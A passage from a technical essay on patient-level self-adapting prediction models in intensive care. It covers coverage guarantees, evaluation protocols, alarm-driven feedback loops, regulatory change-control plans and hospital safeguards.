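Gibbs and Candès use γ = 0.005 and start at α₁ = 0.1, so after T forecasts the share of misses can differ from 0.1 by at most 181/T. For a ten-day stay with daily forecasts, that bound is 18.1. The difference can never exceed 0.9, so the guarantee adds no information until after 201 forecasts. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 5 percentage points takes 3,620 forecasts, which is nearly ten years of daily forecasts or just under 13 days with a glucose sensor that gives a reading every five minutes.

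The method also adjusts very little in ten days. Even if the outcome fell outside the interval every day, αₜ would drop only from 0.1 to 0.055. A much larger step makes it adjust too much. With γ at 0.5, a single miss lowers αₜ to −0.35, which makes the interval infinitely wide for at least a week.

*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that some of this instability is unavoidable. Even perfect 90% intervals sometimes miss by chance, so over ten days 35% of patients would have no misses and 26% would have two or more. A rule that forces every patient's observed coverage close to 90% must therefore widen and narrow the intervals in response to chance.

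Their theorem shows that if the permitted deviation from 90% shrinks no faster than 1/√T, an algorithm can stay within it and still do as well on stable data as ordinary conformal prediction, up to a constant factor. If the permitted deviation shrinks faster, the errors in day-to-day coverage have to accumulate faster. The tightest limit they consider is 1/T, which the constant step of Gibbs and Candès enforces.

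Newer methods aim to recover faster after a change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds on coverage over shorter stretches that don't depend on knowing the size of the change. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) recalculates past errors as the model updates. In one synthetic test it covered 90.5% of outcomes with intervals averaging 2.9 units, while the narrowest competitor averaged 3.9. But that test measured local coverage over 250 steps, and Gibbs and Candès measured it on stock prices over 500 trading days, neither of which is close to a ten-day stay.

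A hospital can get a guarantee for short stays by treating whole patients as the exchangeable units. Suppose it has replayed the complete adaptation procedure on 99 past patients and recorded the size of each one's forecast error on day 3. If the new patient is exchangeable with them, her error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. An interval that extends the 90th smallest past error on either side of her forecast then has a 90% probability of containing her actual value, even if this is her first adapted forecast.

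This guarantee holds only on average across patients. If the interval always contains the true value for 80% of patients and contains it half the time for the other 20%, coverage is still exactly 90%. The guarantee is also of little use for rare yes-or-no events, because always predicting "no" is right 98% of the time when the event rate is 2%.

### Testing on the days that matter

Lee and Hauskrecht switch models to cope with sudden deterioration, but they don't report separate results for the days around it.

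Li and colleagues show two operations in which blood pressure dropped sharply. In one, with forecasts 15 minutes ahead, adaptation cut the average error by 52%, from 9.86 to 4.75 mmHg. Over the whole test group, at the same sampling interval, it cut the error by less than 2%. The example therefore shows what the method can do at its best, but it is little evidence of how well the method will handle the next sudden drop.

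Lu and Nemati plot one patient's predicted risk, which rises as intubation approaches, and attribute the rise to adaptation. But any useful model's forecast should rise as breathing gets worse. The plot would be informative if it included the unadapted model's forecasts for the same patient and came with a summary over all 104 patients at Site A who needed a ventilator.

A proper test would line up all deteriorating patients by onset time and compare the models at each step before and after it. The results before onset would show whether adaptation delays the warning, and the later results would show how long the adapted model takes to catch up with the population model. The test also needs stable patients at the same point in their stay, because a model that always forecasts low pressure would catch every drop.

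Such events are scarce even in large data sets. If 5% of about 1,000 test patients developed sepsis and a model caught 60% of the cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to 73%.

### Chance and other hospitals

*Machine learning for medical imaging* points out that benchmark results depend on the random starting values, small differences in settings, and which patients happen to be in the training data. Repeating the adaptation on the same test patients captures only a small part of this variation.

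For example, AdaTTT's gain of 1 AUROC point at Site A, on a scale of 0 to 100, is less certain than the stated error of its AUROC suggests, which is 0.05 points over 20 runs. With only 104 positive cases, a standard approximation gives each AUROC a standard error of about 2.4 points from the choice of patients alone. The comparison is more precise because both models scored the same patients. But even if the two estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the gain is about 1.1 points, which is as large as the gain.

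Resampling the test patients takes almost no computation and would show this uncertainty. Repeating the whole split also captures variation from training, but it requires training a new population model each time.

Tests at outside hospitals also need a close look. In the blood-pressure study, the bank of similar patients for the second hospital came from that hospital's own records, so the test shows how the system performs at a hospital with a large archive, not at one that has just installed it. In the ventilator study, Lu and Nemati say they sampled MIMIC-IV at random, but ventilation was involved in 15.4% of the original stays and only 11.8% of the sampled ones. A random sample of 2,069 stays would almost never differ by that much, so some other selection probably took place.

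### A minimal test protocol

Researchers can carry out all of the following on past records, before any live trial.

1. Put all of a person's admissions in the same group. Choose the learning rate, number of steps, discount and switching rule on development patients, then freeze them.
2. Replay each test stay in order and save every forecast before loading the outcome. This prevents the kind of leak that the printed switching rule in intensive care would allow.
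3. Run the adapted model, the frozen population model, a copy of the last window and the shrunken personal rate on the same patients. Add the three-input regression if the targets are yes-or-no events.
4. Report log loss, the observed-to-expected ratio and the calibration slope by day of stay, along with precision and recall at an alarm rate the ward can handle. Separate new events from repeated ones.
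5. Calculate the change in error for every patient. Report the share who get worse, the 90th percentile of the change, and the results for groups chosen in advance.
6. Compare the models before and after the onset of deterioration, with stable patients at the same point in their stay as controls.
7. Resample whole patients to get confidence intervals for the differences between models, and repeat the training split at least a few times.
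8. Repeat the test at another hospital, first without any of its past data and then with it.
9. Before looking at the test results, set the smallest gain over the best simple baseline that would justify adaptation, and the largest loss that is acceptable in any group. If the method misses either limit, keep the population model.

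## Using a model that changes at the bedside

Staff on a ward act on a model's forecasts, so the forecasts can affect patients in a way they can't when researchers test the model on old records. An adaptive model then trains on outcomes that its own earlier forecasts helped to cause, and a patient's personal model can learn the wrong patterns within a day.

### Three days of alarms

Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of dangerously low blood pressure each day if nobody intervenes, and the population model forecasts 40% every night. A forecast of 30% or more sets off an alarm, and the team gives her fluids, which cut the risk to 10%. The hospital also updates her model every night, each time starting again from the population model and shifting its log-odds by 0.77, the size of one gradient step in the earlier intensive-care example. The shift is up if her blood pressure became dangerously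 low that day and down if it didn't.

| Day | Forecast the night before | Alarm and fluids? | Actual risk | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.40 | yes | 10% | normal |
| Tuesday | 0.24 | no | 40% | falls |
| Wednesday | 0.59 | yes | 10% | normal |

Her blood pressure stays normal on Monday because she gets fluids. The update treats Monday's forecast as too high and lowers the next one to 24%, so she gets no alarm and no fluids on Tuesday. When her pressure falls, the update raises the forecast again. The population model alone would have forecast a 10% risk on all three days.

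The update goes wrong because it compares a forecast made before the fluids with an outcome after them. The fluids appear in Monday's record, but only as an input to Tuesday's forecast. A switching rule would have the same problem, because a rival model that had forecast 10% for Monday would have a log loss of 0.11, against 0.51 for the population model, even though the population model was right about her risk without treatment.

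For events that staff order themselves, the error goes in the opposite direction. If the team orders a lactate test with every alarm, Monday's test raises the predicted chance of another on Tuesday. If staff then order the test because of that forecast, they make it come true. The adapted model can also learn a ward's routine, such as X-raying every ventilated patient each morning. It will soon forecast those X-rays very accurately, but the forecasts give staff no new information. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) makes a similar point about shared models, which learn what doctors do rather than what the best protocols recommend.

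### Evidence from retrained models

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls a loop self-negating when people respond to a prediction by preventing the outcome. The best evidence on its effects in intensive care is a simulation by Vaid and colleagues that used 130,000 critical-care admissions from two health systems. According to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023), retraining a model that predicted death reduced its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, by 9% to 39%. No updating method worked in every scenario.

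According to a figure caption published by Newswise, when an alarm helps at-risk patients avoid a bad outcome, the hospital's records capture the better outcome. A later model trained on those records then learns from very sick patients who did well, without the information that an alarm was the reason. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that one model can also spoil the data for another. For example, a kidney injury alarm may prevent some of the deaths that a mortality model would have learned from.

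Retraining can also increase false alarms. If doctors record a diagnosis partly because the software suggested it, some false alarms enter the next training set as true cases. Adam and colleagues wrote about similar feedback loops in 2020 and about error amplification in 2022. *MLHOps* (2023), a guide to running machine learning in hospitals, warns that retraining can amplify errors and increase false positives.

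This evidence concerns shared models that developers retrain on many patients. The size of the loss in a simulation must also depend on assumptions about how often staff respond and how well the treatment works. I still expect the problem to be worse for personal models, because a personal model may have only two or three days of data, all of which an alarm may have changed, while a shared model learns from many patients whom no alarm affected.

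### Getting approval for a model that keeps changing

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a medical device. A law passed in December 2022 allows an exception if the FDA has already authorised a "predetermined change control plan" that covers the change. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a nonbinding FDA guidance reissued in August 2025, explains what such a plan should contain.

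A plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Manufacturers also have to say whether software or a person makes the changes, and whether every device gets the same ones. The 2024 edition mentions changes that differ between hospitals or individual patients, and calls for manufacturers to identify the local conditions that justify them. Updates can be as frequent as those of a continuously learning model. According to a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the current edition still calls for manufacturers to state whether changes are automatic or manual, and global or local.

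The guidance doesn't rule out a model that updates itself for each patient, but some of its recommendations are hard to apply to one. The FDA says it will consider plans with automatic updates, suggests limiting how far they can go, and prefers a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, and should not release it if it fails. Nightly updates for 1,000 patients would produce 1,000 new versions a night, each for one person whose future data aren't yet available for testing. A manufacturer would presumably have to seek approval for the updating procedure and its limits, and test that procedure on past patients. In a January 2025 webinar on the guidance, FDA staff recommended discussing automatic or local changes with the agency before applying.

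One of the guidance's hypothetical examples shows where a plan stops applying. A patient monitor detects the onset of instability in intensive care, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin. After retraining, the model can also predict instability in advance. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability under the existing plan and has to make a new submission.

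Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms couldn't change in use. That report is two years old, and the FDA may since have authorised a device that updates itself for each patient. Most manufacturers of AI devices weren't using change control plans between 2023 and 2025, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices*. Other countries may adopt similar plans, since an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for them.

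The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also lets providers of high-risk systems specify changes in advance. A change covered by the original assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification, so it doesn't require a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, the Act requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This risk is similar to the problem in the three-day example.

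### Measuring whether the alarms help

An accurate forecast helps a patient only if somebody acts on it and the action works. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* therefore recommends comparing AI-guided care with usual care. A randomised trial is the most direct way to do this. However, *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out that trials typically take at least a year, by which time the model may be out of date. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that uses data from ordinary care and allows the model to change during the study.

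Their method extends regression discontinuity. If a hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk of at least 30% and nobody below that, patients at 29% and 31% are very similar, but only those at 31% are treated. A jump in outcomes at 30% therefore estimates the treatment's effect on patients near that threshold.

Updating complicates this comparison because each patient's score now depends on data from earlier patients. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues describe patient i, in order of arrival, as follows:

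Rᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ, earlier patients' data)

Aᵢ = 1 if Rᵢ ≥ Cᵢ, otherwise 0

Yᵢ = g(Xᵢ, Aᵢ, chance)

X stands for the patient's characteristics, R for her risk score, C for the current threshold, A for whether she is assigned the treatment, and Y for her outcome. Earlier patients can affect her outcome only by changing her score and therefore her treatment.

The method calculates the score each patient would have had under every version of the model and threshold. If the threshold rises from 10% to 15% during the study, for example, a patient with a 12% risk gets the treatment only if she arrives before the change. Two patients with the same scores can therefore be treated differently, which makes them useful to compare. A regression then estimates every patient's outcome with and without treatment. The final estimate averages the differences between these two outcomes, with more weight on patients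 whose scores under the current model are close to the chosen risk level.

This assumes that expected outcomes, with or without treatment, change smoothly as the scores change, so that only the treatment can cause a jump at the threshold. Researchers must also be able to reconstruct the scores from the recorded data, and staff must not adjust the inputs to push a patient over the threshold.

The researchers tested the method on simulated programmes to prevent heart disease, and estimated the effect at the final threshold after 3,000 patients. In the first row of the table, for example, the threshold began at 10%, moved after every 100 patients so that about 30% of people would get a referral, and settled near 18%.

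| What changed | Outcome | True effect | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, to limit referrals | Attending a preventive visit | 0.247 | 0.240 (0.193 to 0.288) |
| Threshold, for a new drug | Cholesterol, mg/dL | −1.74 | −2.04 (−3.06 to −1.01) |
| Threshold, to reach a target benefit | Cholesterol, mg/dL | −2.70 | −2.95 (−3.90 to −2.01) |
| Model, by recalibration | Cardiovascular event | 0.090 | 0.132 (0.039 to 0.225) |
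| Model, by removing race and gender | Cardiovascular event | 0.090 | 0.128 (0.034 to 0.221) |

(Taken literally, the positive effects in the last two rows mean that treatment caused more events, which may just be how the simulation coded the outcome.)

The estimates are least accurate when the model itself changes, with errors of over 40% in these two runs. Over 2,000 repetitions of each simulation, the method still had less bias and a smaller squared error than four alternatives.

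Methods that assume any one patient has a negligible influence on the model don't transfer directly to personal models, because in self-adaptation the patient's own record changes the model. Treating each day as a separate patient wouldn't solve this, since Monday's fluids can affect Tuesday's blood pressure.

But a simpler method, ordinary regression discontinuity, may work if the population model, the updating procedure and the threshold all stay fixed. A patient's score on her third night then depends only on her own record, so researchers could apply the simpler method to everyone's third night. They would need the newer method only if the hospital also retrained the population model or moved the threshold during the study.

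Both methods measure whether treatment helps patients near the threshold, but not whether adaptation improves on the population model. To test adaptation, a hospital could run both models and randomise patients only when one would raise an alarm and the other wouldn't, as on Tuesday in the example. The updating procedure could stay the same throughout the trial even though the parameters changed every night.

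### Safeguards and what they cost

A hospital could **limit the change** by keeping every forecast's log-odds within 0.3 of the population model's. In the example, Tuesday's forecast would then be 0.33 instead of 0.24, and the patient would get her fluids. But the limit also shrinks useful corrections. For a patient who gets insulin every day, it would let a forecast of 5% rise only to 7%. Limiting the parameters directly is less reliable, because many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the forecast.

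Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues also recommend waiting before the first update, pulling each new version towards the previous one, and updating less often, so that the model doesn't follow random noise. Their advice is for models that learn from a stream of patients, but waiting three days to first update a personal model in intensive care would exclude more than half of the stays in MIMIC-III.

A hospital can keep the population model running alongside the adapted one and let either raise an alarm, so that an update to the adapted model can't silence a warning from the population model. This takes little extra computing, but it produces more alarms. If each model flags 10 patients in 100, and 6 of them are the same, staff have to respond to 14. Treatment prompted by an alarm also changes the population model's later inputs, so that model isn't an untouched control.

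The system could leave a day's outcome out of the nightly update if an alarm had prompted preventive treatment. Monday's normal blood pressure would then not have lowered Tuesday's forecast. But this leaves even fewer days to learn from, and the patients with the most alarms lose the most days. It also requires a record of which treatments were responses to alarms. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid and his co-authors similarly recommend that health systems track everyone affected by a model's predictions.

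A hospital should log enough to reproduce each forecast, because after a missed deterioration, investigators need to know what the model forecast that night and why. A software version number isn't enough if every patient has different parameters. The hospital can save each adapted output layer. At about 0.6 megabytes per patient per night, this takes roughly 220 gigabytes a year for 1,000 occupied beds. Or it can save the inputs and settings and rerun the update, which takes less storage but requires the exact code, any random choices it made, and the patient's record as it stood that night, before later corrections. Either way, the log should also include the threshold, which model the system chose, and whether anyone saw the alarm.

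In its guidance, the FDA asks how users will see version information when they review a device's outputs, and whether there is a plan for returning to an earlier version. Going back is easy if each night's update starts from the population model, because the hospital only has to turn the updates off. The saved layers are harder to manage because they come from individual patients' health data and need the same protection as the records.
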